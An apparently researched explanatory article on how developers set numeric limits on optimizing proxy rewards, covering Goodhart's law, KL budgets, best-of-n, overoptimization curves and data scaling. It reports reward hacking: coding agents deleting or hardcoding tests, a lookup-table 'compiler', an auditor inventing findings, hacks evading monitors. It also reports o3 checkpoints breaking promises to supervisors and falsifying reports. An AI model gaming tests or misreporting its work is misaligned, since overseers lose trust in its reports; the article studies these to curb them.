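# How AI developers should set and justify numeric limits on optimizing proxy rewards

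## What does it mean to limit the optimization of a proxy?

Developers improve AI models by training them to maximize a score. This score is usually called a proxy reward because it stands in for what the developer wants, which is too slow, expensive or vague to measure millions of times. Raising the score usually improves the model at first, but past some point the score keeps rising while the model gets worse at its intended task. An optimization limit is a number that caps how far a developer pushes a model towards a higher proxy reward.

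Coding agents are language models that write, run and edit software with little supervision. Their most common proxy reward is a set of tests. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), an investigation of such agents, describes how developers usually set this up. The developer finds an old bug report in a public code repository along with the fix that people wrote, resets the code to its state before the fix, and asks the agent to repair it. The developer then checks the agent's code with tests that the old code fails and the fixed code passes. Passing these tests approximates fixing the bug correctly, but an agent can also pass by deleting tests, writing code that recognizes the test inputs, or making the program exit early with a success status.

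*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. OpenAI's agent Codex had to write a C compiler and could see only one of two sets of tests. A search program ran the agent repeatedly, favouring candidates that passed more of the visible tests. One candidate was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. For a later candidate, the agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and saved the outputs in a 2,900-line table, so the candidate could look up the answers instead of compiling anything. This candidate passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search chose it over the real compiler.

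The visible tests were the proxy here. True quality is how good an output is by the standard the proxy stands in for. The hidden tests measured it imperfectly because they too are a finite list. Reward hacking is scoring well on the proxy by means the developer did not intend. Overoptimization is a broader term for optimizing a proxy past the point where true quality stops rising and begins to fall. Blatant tricks were rare in the SpecBench runs. More often, an agent built something like a database whose features each worked alone but broke when a query combined them. One such database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

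### Where the scores come from

Tests, one kind of automatic check, pass some wrong programs and fail some correct ones. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), an account of reward design by Alibaba's model developers, calls all such checks "proxies for intent, never the intent itself."

No program can check whether a summary is helpful or advice is sound. For work like that, developers use a reward model, which is a model trained on preference comparisons to score outputs. People read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training adjusts the reward model until its scores predict their choices. In the standard form, the predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

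P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r is the score. Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. The zero point of a reward model is arbitrary, a nuisance for anyone who wants to state a limit in reward points.

Developers optimize against these scores in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, the proxy scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs likelier, repeating this for many steps. In best-of-n sampling, the developer draws n outputs for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing the parameters. Developers can also rewrite the model's standing instructions until the score improves. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites a production system in which one revised prompt raised a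 judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt included vocabulary the judge favoured, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms. In the regressional variant, selecting the highest scores also selects for measurement errors that inflate them. In the extremal variant, optimization pushes outputs into a range where the earlier relation between proxy and quality no longer holds. In the causal variant, an intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal, as when a teacher raises marks by altering them. In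 the adversarial variant, another agent with different goals exploits the proxy.

These mechanisms do not all call for a limit. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work through the simplest regressional case, in which the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise and both follow a normal distribution. Expected true quality then rises by

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

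for each extra point of proxy reward. If the noise varies as much as the quality does, every point of proxy buys half a point of quality. The proxy flatters the model, but more optimization still helps, and the only reason to stop is cost. A fall in true quality needs some other kind of noise or another mechanism. Gao and his co-authors mostly blame the extremal one, and they illustrate it with length: if longer answers were better throughout the reward model's training data, the reward model will keep paying for length well past the point where it helps. They also warn that their models were too weak for adversarial behaviour, so their measurements may not carry over to models that are capable of it.

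### Measuring how far a model has moved

To cap optimization one needs a measure of it. The standard choice compares the optimized model with the reference policy, meaning the model before the optimization in question. ("Policy" is the field's word for a model regarded as a probability distribution over outputs.) If p(y) is the probability that the optimized model gives output y to some prompt and q(y) is the probability under the reference policy, the KL divergence is

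KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / q(y) ).

To estimate the KL divergence between the new model and the original, developers sample outputs from the new model, calculate how many times more likely each one is under the new model than under the original, and average the logarithms of these ratios. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Two identical models are 0 nats apart. If the original model chose evenly between two answers and the new model picks one of them 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.37 nats. In practice, developers also average over many prompts.

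Best-of-n has a convenient formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 4, log 4 is 1.39, and subtracting 0.75 leaves about 0.64 nats. For n = 61 the result is about 3.1 nats, and for n = 1,400 it is about 6.2. Because the result grows logarithmically, even the largest search Gao and colleagues ran, with n = 60,000, comes to only 10 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Selection can at most return the better output every time, which is a move of log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to the truth when every single output is improbable, so that the n draws almost never repeat. This is usually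 the case for long free-form answers, but not for a yes-or-no classification.

The same paper shows that the chosen output scores higher on the proxy than a fresh draw from the reference policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time. That limit is 80% for n = 4 and about 98% for n = 61. Most of the possible improvement in this win rate comes in the first few nats.

### The units of a limit

KL divergence is only one of the units in which developers can state a limit.

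| Unit | What it controls | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Average movement away from the reference policy | The direction of the movement, and large changes confined to a few prompts |
| KL penalty weight | The price of movement, in proxy reward | How far the model ends up moving |
| Likelihood ratio | How many times likelier any output may become | Faults already common in the reference policy |
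| n in best-of-n | How many candidates the scorer chooses among | How bad the scorer's favourites are |
| Training steps | The length of a run | How much each step changes the model |
| Proxy score | The quantity under optimization | Whether quality or an exploit produced the score |
| Compute | The resources a run consumes | How efficiently the run uses them |

KL divergence has the firmest theory behind it, but the same amount of KL can have different effects in different settings. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to produce the same gain in true quality, and also the same damage. A limit of 6 nats taken from best-of-n experiments therefore cannot simply transfer to a reinforcement learning run. A model can also drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which raises KL without increasing the reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter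 behaviour substantially at low KL. Similarly, Wahi points out that if the reference policy already finds an exploit occasionally, optimization can concentrate on it with little increase in KL.

A cap on the likelihood ratio is stricter than a cap on KL, because it applies to every output separately, whereas KL is an average over outputs. Best-of-n automatically makes no output more than n times as likely, because it can only return an output it has drawn, and the chance of drawing an output at least once in n tries is at most n times the chance of drawing it in one. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives a family of bounds that leads to the same conclusion. Reinforcement learning does not guarantee such a cap, and a developer would struggle to verify one because nobody can list all the outputs of a language model. The difference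 between the two limits matters most for rare, severe failures, because a rare output can become many times more common under a modest KL limit.

Training steps are the easiest measure of optimization to track but among the hardest to interpret. In Gao et al.'s runs without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the steps meant about four times the KL. The relationship between steps and KL also changes with the learning rate and batch size.

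The proxy score has one advantage over KL. When the same researchers plotted true quality against proxy score, reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike than when plotted against KL. But a threshold of "2.5 points" doesn't carry over to the next reward model, which will have a different zero and scale, unless the developer first rescales both models' scores. The researchers had to recentre their scores so that the starting model averaged zero.

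Prompt optimization needs its own units, such as the number of words a revision may change. Wahi separates limits on the text from limits on the behaviour it induces, since one added line can change a model's answers far more than a long addition does. I think capping the size of edits is useful for review but only weakly limits optimization.

### Caps, penalties and stopping rules

Developers can use the same unit in different ways during training. With a hard cap, they maximize the proxy reward among all models within, say, 5 nats of KL divergence from the reference policy. In best-of-n sampling, the developer sets the cap by choosing n before drawing any samples, and the bound holds however flawed the scorer is. In reinforcement learning, the developer has to estimate KL during the run and reject or undo updates that exceed the cap.

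A penalty puts a price on movement instead. Training maximizes

average proxy reward − β · KL,

where β is the penalty weight. The best possible solution gives each output a probability proportional to q(y) · e^(r(y)/β). Suppose a flaw in the reward model awards one undeserved point to a certain kind of answer. With β = 1, that answer's odds against an otherwise equal one rise by a factor of 2.7. With β = 0.1 they rise by a factor of about 22,000. No ceiling on KL appears anywhere in the objective, so a proxy that pays enough for an exploit will buy as much movement as the exploit requires. The weight also depends on the reward's scale, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A published β without the reward scale gives a reader almost no idea how far the model moved.

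A stopping rule ends a training run when a chosen measure reaches a set value. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a model's true quality depended only on the KL it had reached, regardless of the penalty weight, so a penalty acted much like stopping early. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

A useful stopping rule needs a second measurement, besides the proxy reward, that training does not optimize. Qwen Team trained a coding agent against tests while a separate monitor recorded which successes relied on shortcuts, such as looking up the original fix online. When shortcuts were not penalized, the test pass rate could stay high late in training even as the rate of passes achieved without them dropped sharply. A rule based on the pass rate would have let that run continue. Developers also need saved copies of the model from before the trouble began, because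 the harm has already started by the time the rule is triggered.

### Limits on capability and compute

Public debate in late 2026 has been about a different sort of limit. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that AI companies compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki also suggested common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed people, but did not say what the first limit should be, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

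Those limits cap how capable a model may become, regardless of how well its training reward matches what its developer wants. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that the proposed measure describes a model after pretraining, when it has learned to predict text, and does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Most optimization of proxy rewards happens during reinforcement learning, so a company could comply with a perplexity limit and still train a model against a faulty test suite indefinitely.

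Both kinds of limit use units that are hard to compare. Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, objects that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token and makes a naive comparison misleading. Comparing nats across training methods raises a similar problem.

A ceiling on total training compute is even less like a limit on a proxy. It covers pretraining as well as everything after it, and it restricts capability less as training becomes more efficient. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a staff member of the evaluation group METR who prefers perplexity to compute for that reason. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, reports that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, has said that most Claude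 models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Overoptimization can occur at a far smaller scale. Gao and his co-authors produced it in a model with 1.2 billion parameters, which no proposed capability limit would include.

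## How does true quality change as a proxy is optimized harder?

Researchers observed true quality rise and then fall before anyone had a formula for this pattern. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts under a range of KL penalties, so some models moved much further from the reference policy than others. Labelers then compared the results with the dataset's reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preference.

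Finding the peak takes many more measurements, and each requires a large number of human judgments. To avoid collecting them, Gao and colleagues replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. It scored 100,000 pairs of answers, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair counted as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for validation. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning, and scored the outputs with the gold model.

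Single prompts are too erratic to show a pattern. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, a small proxy picked "A sponge". From 100 it picked an answer about a tornado, with a much lower gold score, and from 30,000 it picked one about potholes, which the gold model scored above the sponge. The pattern appears only in averages over many prompts. (The pothole is also a reminder that the gold model is a stand-in.)

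### The curve and its peak

Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, and R for the gain in average gold score over that policy. Gao and colleagues found that

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are coefficients fitted separately for each method and proxy. This β is unrelated to the penalty weight, which is also called β. Roughly, α describes how much quality improves per unit of distance at first, and β describes how quickly that gain declines as distance grows.

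The researchers settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They tested the reinforcement learning formula less strictly, by fitting it to the early part of each curve and extending it. That formula fails very close to the reference policy, where its slope is infinite.

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd. Setting this to zero puts the peak at

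d* = α/2β,

which is a KL of α²/4β². The gain there is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper labels α/2β the maximum gold score, but by the formula it is the distance at which the maximum falls.) Take α = 1 and β = 0.2, round numbers chosen for illustration. The peak is at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which is about best-of-1,400. The gain is 1.25 standard deviations of the gold score. By the same formula the whole gain would be gone at 25 nats, but best-of-n would need about 200 billion samples to get that far. The curve is nearly flat around the top, so stopping a little early costs little quality.

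For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, and the peak falls at

d* = exp(α/β − 1).

The exponential makes this peak much harder to locate. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.36, again invented numbers, which put the peak at 35 nats. A real β 10% higher or lower would move the peak to 21 or 65 nats, while the same errors move the best-of-n peak in the earlier example only to 5.2 or 7.7 nats. A developer who fits the curve to the early part of a reinforcement learning run should therefore expect only a rough estimate of where true quality will peak.

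### What moves the peak

Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so their curves peaked later and higher. The change was smooth enough that the researchers could predict the peak gold score for one size of proxy from the others. More training data also helped, though the trend was less regular. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

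A developer cannot infer how much optimization a proxy can take from its accuracy on held-out comparisons. Gao and colleagues did find weak evidence that proxies with equal validation loss performed about equally well under optimization, whether they reached that loss through size or data. But Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found otherwise for a newer kind of proxy, a language model that reads two answers and names the better one. They trained some of these judges to reason first and others to answer at once, then used both kinds to train story-writing models. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed more often with the 32-billion-parameter judge that served as gold. Yet the judges that answered at once produced the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons, and their models lost less afterwards, an average of 60 points against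 130 on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess. The two kinds of judge also had different training methods, so reasoning itself may not explain the gap.

Retraining the reward model partway through moves the peak too. Gao and colleagues calculated that if α and β stay the same in each of k rounds and the distances add up, the final score rises by β·d·log k. The peak moves k times as far out, because each round can go as far as a single run could. In simulations with a gold model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimization shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds. A developer who retrains the reward model can therefore justify a longer run, but not one that grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

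### Whether a limit transfers

The KL at which true quality peaks does not carry over from best-of-n to reinforcement learning, and it may not even carry over between two reinforcement learning runs. This makes a KL limit much less useful, because a developer may not be able to measure it once and apply it elsewhere. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model and checked it at three early points. Logged KL rose from 0.001 to 0.007 and the proxy reward climbed, while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. That is a difference of only 14 answers, but by the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 had dropped by 43 percentage points. In the best-of-n example above, quality was still improving at nearly a thousand times the KL of 0.007.

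Part of the discrepancy may come from a difference in units. Training software often logs KL as an average per token, whereas the best-of-n formula gives it per answer. If that happened here, the KL for a 300-token answer would be about 2 nats. A limit of "0.01 nats" is ambiguous unless the developer specifies whether it is per token or per answer.

The KL penalty, which Gao and colleagues found to act like early stopping, has a further drawback as a safeguard. At any given KL, it raised the proxy score without raising the gold score. A tight penalty can also stop a run much too early. When Raychev and colleagues varied the penalty weight, the loosest setting reached a peak gold rating above 1,100 Elo points, while the tightest stayed below 400. Their runs don't show where a still looser penalty would begin to lower the gold rating.

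Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. If this held generally, a developer could find the peak on a small model, which takes less compute, and use it for a large one.

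Two sizes are limited evidence, and newer results are less consistent. With reasoning judges, Raychev and colleagues saw a 4-billion-parameter policy peak at around step 320 and an 8-billion one at around step 130, while two smaller policies kept improving almost to the end of the 460 steps. With judges that answered immediately, the 8-billion policy was at its best at step 450. Steps don't measure distance in nats, so the larger policy may have covered the same distance in fewer steps. But with reasoning judges, a 320-step limit based on the 4-billion policy would have let the 8-billion one train for more than twice as many steps as it took to peak.

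### Training without a separate reward model

Many developers skip the reward model. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they train the language model itself to favour the preferred answer in each comparison over the rejected one by more than the reference policy did. A penalty weight again controls how far the model moves. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but that doesn't guarantee it avoids overoptimization.

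In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, also overoptimize. They used each method at seven penalty weights to train models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of summaries. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with the dataset's human-written ones, and its preference for the models' summaries rose and then fell as KL grew. Most of the loosely constrained runs peaked after a quarter of the data, so a single full pass through the comparisons was too long for them.

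Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in √KL, the form of Gao's best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The results support a hump-shaped curve in √KL more than they support either formula, and two formulas that give similar predictions over the measured range can still give different ones beyond it.

The metrics a developer sees during training were little help in finding where quality peaked, because neither the training loss nor the model's accuracy at telling preferred answers from rejected ones was closely related to summary quality. Rafailov and colleagues attribute this to the fact that very different models can fit the same finite set of comparisons equally well. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. A model that splits its answers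 evenly between A and B fits the data perfectly, but so does a model that always gives answer C, which nobody has rated.

Small models fared worst in these experiments. The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimize almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to it and hardly declined at all under IPO. By contrast, Gao and colleagues saw equal peaks across model sizes, and Raychev's largest policy declined early. The three results do not strictly contradict one another because the training methods differ, but a developer who wants to apply a small model's limit to a large model has to test it on the large one.

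### How the limit should grow with data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how the KL budget K should depend on M, the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Their answer is that the best achievable gain in true quality grows in proportion to

√min(log M, K).

The argument starts from a simple picture. There is a large stock of possible answers, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and any given prompt makes a fraction p of them relevant. Two ceilings then apply to any policy, however cleverly the developer uses the data:

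gain ≤ σ√(2K)

gain ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM))

The ceiling that depends on K comes from the divergence budget, since a policy within K nats of the reference can shift only a limited amount of probability onto the best answers. The ceiling that depends on M comes from the data, since M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, about 2pM of them relevant to the prompt, and the data contain no information about any others. The best anyone can do is pick the top relevant answer, and the best of m normal draws lies about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average.

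The lower ceiling limits quality. As long as K is below about log(pM), a larger budget can improve quality. Above that, the comparisons provide no further basis for selection. Aouad and colleagues also constructed a dataset and proxy that come within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling once K and M are large. They conclude that K should grow like log(pM), since a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimization. The ceilings flatten but don't fall. Quality falls because of errors in a particular proxy, which this theory does not model.

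To test the dependence on data, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as gold and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on M of its comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000. They then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded each proxy's highest average gold score. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that score, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. The line in √log M also explained between 95% and 99% for the other proxies, for noisy labels, and for a second method that imitates ideal reinforcement learning by reweighting the samples.

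Returns to data diminish very fast. The exact form is less certain, because log M without the square root explained 99.0% for the smallest proxy and did slightly better than √log M when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, √log M did better in the tests. The researchers added data by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more varied ones.

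A bigger gap for setting limits is that these fits describe the height of the peak, not the KL at which it occurs. The advice to let K grow with log M rests on the theory, and nobody has yet checked it by plotting the KL at the peak against M.

Suppose a developer takes the advice at face value, having found a peak at 6 nats using a reward model trained on 30,000 comparisons, and then collects ten times as many. By the upper bound, the budget may rise by log 10, or 2.3 nats, to 8.3. The construction that nearly reaches the ceiling has √M where the bound has M, which halves the increase and gives 7.2 nats. For best-of-n, this means n could rise from about 1,100 to between 3,500 and 11,000. The achievable gain would rise by only about 11%, since the ratio of √log 300,000 to √log 30,000 is about 1.11. The unknown fraction p affects K but not the increase in K, so a developer can use the theory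 to adjust a limit it has already measured but not to set the first one.

### Curves with other shapes

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four ways true quality may change as n increases in best-of-n: it may keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. They call the peak of the rise-and-fall curve the hacking threshold. They also state a theorem that the curve can change direction at most once. This would make the threshold easy to find, because a developer could stop at the first decline in true quality.

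The theorem is too strong as stated. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give a more careful version. Rank all answers to a prompt by proxy score, let u run from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average true quality at rank u. The expected quality of best-of-n is then

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. As n grows, the weight n·uⁿ⁻¹ piles up at the top ranks. With n = 64, about half the chosen answers come from the top 1%. Gui and colleagues prove that V can turn no more often than Q does, so a single turn is guaranteed only if Q turns once at most.

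True quality can fall and then recover as a proxy is optimized harder, so stopping at the first decline can miss a higher peak. Suppose, as a made-up example, that quality is 0 in the bottom tenth of the proxy's ranking, 2 from there to the 90th percentile, 1 from the 90th to the 99th, and 2 in the top 1%. The expected quality of best-of-n rises to 1.81 at n = 2, falls to 1.29 at n = 25, and rises to 1.95 by n = 300. A developer who stopped at the first decline would choose n = 2 and miss the higher quality at n = 300.

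The reverse mistake, assuming that quality will keep rising because it has risen so far, is more dangerous. If a flaw affects only the top 0.1% of answers by proxy score, about 10% of selected answers will have it when the highest-scoring of n = 100 answers is chosen, and 63% will at n = 1,000. Quality that is still rising at the largest n a developer has tested may therefore fall at a larger one. Whether it ever falls depends on the proxy's rarest and largest errors, and no finite sample can show whether it will.

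Gui and colleagues found few declines in true quality in real data. Across 65 combinations of task and reward model, the few failures were all in code generation. But those pools held only 32 answers per prompt, too few to reveal much about the extreme top of the ranking. With 256 answers per prompt, one reward model did fail on mathematics problems when the researchers hid the question from it. Hiding the question lowered its best n from 64 to 4, and by n = 256 accuracy had fallen by 6 percentage points. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also reports the familiar rise and fall in quality for ordinary best-of-n.

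### What a gold model cannot reveal about people

Most of these curves plot another model's score as the measure of true quality. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out a second source of overoptimization, the mismatch between what labelers choose and what people actually want. For example, a labeler may prefer an answer that only looks right. This kind of error cannot occur in a gold-model experiment, because the gold model's score counts as true quality by definition.

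The gold model is also more consistent than people. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether this matters by training models on labels from crowdworkers and from GPT-4. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers about as often as another crowdworker did (65% against 66%). As optimization increased, quality rose and then fell with the crowdworkers' labels but did not fall with GPT-4's, which would have led a developer to optimize for much too long. When the researchers simulated 13 different annotators and randomly flipped a quarter of the training labels, the decline returned. They suspect that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which fails sooner.

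Gao's gold model always preferred the answer it scored higher, so its labels had none of this inconsistency, and the peaks it produced may lie further out than peaks measured with people would. Aouad and colleagues reversed about a third of their labels, and the relation to log M still held. But that noise was random and mostly affected close calls, so more data could average it out, whereas more data would not remove a bias that labelers share. The crowdworkers in AlpacaFarm, for instance, tended to prefer longer answers, and best-of-16 raised the average length from 278 to 570 characters.

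Raychev and colleagues' gold judge was trained on Reddit votes and matched those votes on 79% of human-written story pairs. Nobody checked whether it still matched people's judgments of the stories the models produced after training. In one of the runs it rated highly, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line. A reader who saw more than one of them would probably have marked them down, but the judge compared only two stories at a time.

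Developers can afford to measure at least part of the curve with human raters. Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers $242 to evaluate one model on 805 instructions, so ten checkpoints would have cost about $2,400. But each result had a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so it would be hard to rank two checkpoints three points apart, and neighbouring checkpoints near a flat peak will often be closer than that.

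## Which harms besides lower quality grow with training on a proxy?

A model can get better at its task while getting worse in other ways. For example, a coding agent may write better programs during training while also learning to look for the script that grades them. Measuring the average quality of its programs would not reveal this change. Setting the limit where quality peaks only protects against a decline in quality. Developers may also want to limit how often a model reward hacks, how strongly it acts on what it predicts its grader will reward, and how far misconduct learned from hacking spreads to other tasks.

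### Reward hacking

Wahi points out that a model may use an exploit from the start of training, or find one that raises the score without changing quality. Quality doesn't rise and then fall in either case, so developers need to measure hacking separately.

How much training a model can take before it hacks its reward depends heavily on the reward. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as an auditor that questions other models to uncover bad behaviour. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings looked, and then for identifying a behaviour they had planted. Under both rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. Rosu and Wang then based the reward on a judge's comparison of two investigations of the same model, and devoted half of the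 training to models with nothing to find. Audit quality improved steadily over three passes through the data, and the auditor's score for avoiding false alarms stayed above 99%. A limit measured with the original rewards would have been of little use for this run.

Developers often count hacks with an automated monitor. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that also penalizing the hacks it catches can teach the model to hack in ways the monitor misses. The count then falls while the hacking continues. Their alternative confines what the model learns from detected hacks to a separate set of parameters, which developers delete after training. In small models, this could prevent even hacks the monitor had missed.

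Passes achieved without shortcuts dropped sharply late in the Qwen Team's coding run, so the harm seems to have jumped rather than grown gradually. One run is not enough to predict when the same change would happen in another.

### Models that work out what their grader wants

A model is reward-seeking to the extent that it has some idea of what grades it and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. An agent may hack its reward by skipping hard tests out of habit, with no notion of a grader, while a reward-seeking agent may behave well because it expects the grader to reward good behaviour. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one act alike.

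*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow the grader's preferences or the users' by changing what the models believed about the grader. The researchers generated thousands of synthetic memos, news articles and papers in which, for example, OpenAI's code grader preferred Python lists to be built with list comprehensions and users preferred for-loops. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the first copy wrote more comprehensions than the second, the model was following the grader's preference. The documents gave users the opposite preference because a model that learned only about the grader's preference might assume that users shared it.

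The researchers applied this method to four checkpoints (saved copies) of OpenAI's o3 model from one reinforcement learning run without safety training. For each checkpoint, they fine-tuned 36 models, covering three coding style choices and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented EU regulation. They then tested the models on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later checkpoints sided more with the grader in every pairing that included it. The other pairings changed comparatively little, so the run had not simply made the model more responsive to authority in general.

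An honesty test used only an early and a late checkpoint. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believed the grader rewards completing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader wanted the task completed multiplied the model's odds of breaking its promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. Results were similar in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports. The late checkpoint broke its promise nearly 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. Believing that the grader wanted honesty made it keep its promise.

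These results are the nearest thing to dose-response data from a frontier model, with four data points for coding style and two for honesty. On average, the rate of siding with the grader appears to rise gradually, but the pattern varied between tests. The rise was almost continuous on short Python problems, while on two other sets of tasks the rate barely changed or fell slightly for some pairings. The researchers label the checkpoints only from early to late, without giving training steps or KL, so another developer cannot turn the trend into a numeric limit. They also had no checkpoint from before reinforcement learning, and the early one already showed a 16-point gap on honesty, so the data include no amount of training at which the effect was clearly absent.

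The finding may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not replicate the effect. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their own recipe many times, so they caution that a null result can mean the documents failed to change the model's beliefs. But their evidence for a rise comes from a single run.

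They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks until the models learned to edit the tests. On one of the style choices, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The synthetic documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had probably learned something broader than how to edit them. They measured the gap only once before the training and once after, so it is unclear whether the gap rose steadily.

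### Why a trait can spread when nobody rewards it

None of the o3 run's developers needed to reward an interest in graders for it to grow. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains this kind of growth with the Price equation, borrowed from evolutionary biology. Suppose a training update multiplies the probability of each output by a weight w, which is larger for outputs that score well, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Let z measure how strongly an output shows some trait. The new average of z is the old average of w·z divided by the average of w, so the update changes the average trait by

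Cov(w, z) / average(w).

The covariance is positive if high-scoring outputs tend to show more of the trait, whether or not the trait earned them any reward. To check the prediction, the researchers trained a policy with a small set of actions, for which they could calculate every term exactly. They kept the reward the same and varied how common the trait was at the start and how it correlated with quality. Traits spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative. They then tested the equation on small language models.

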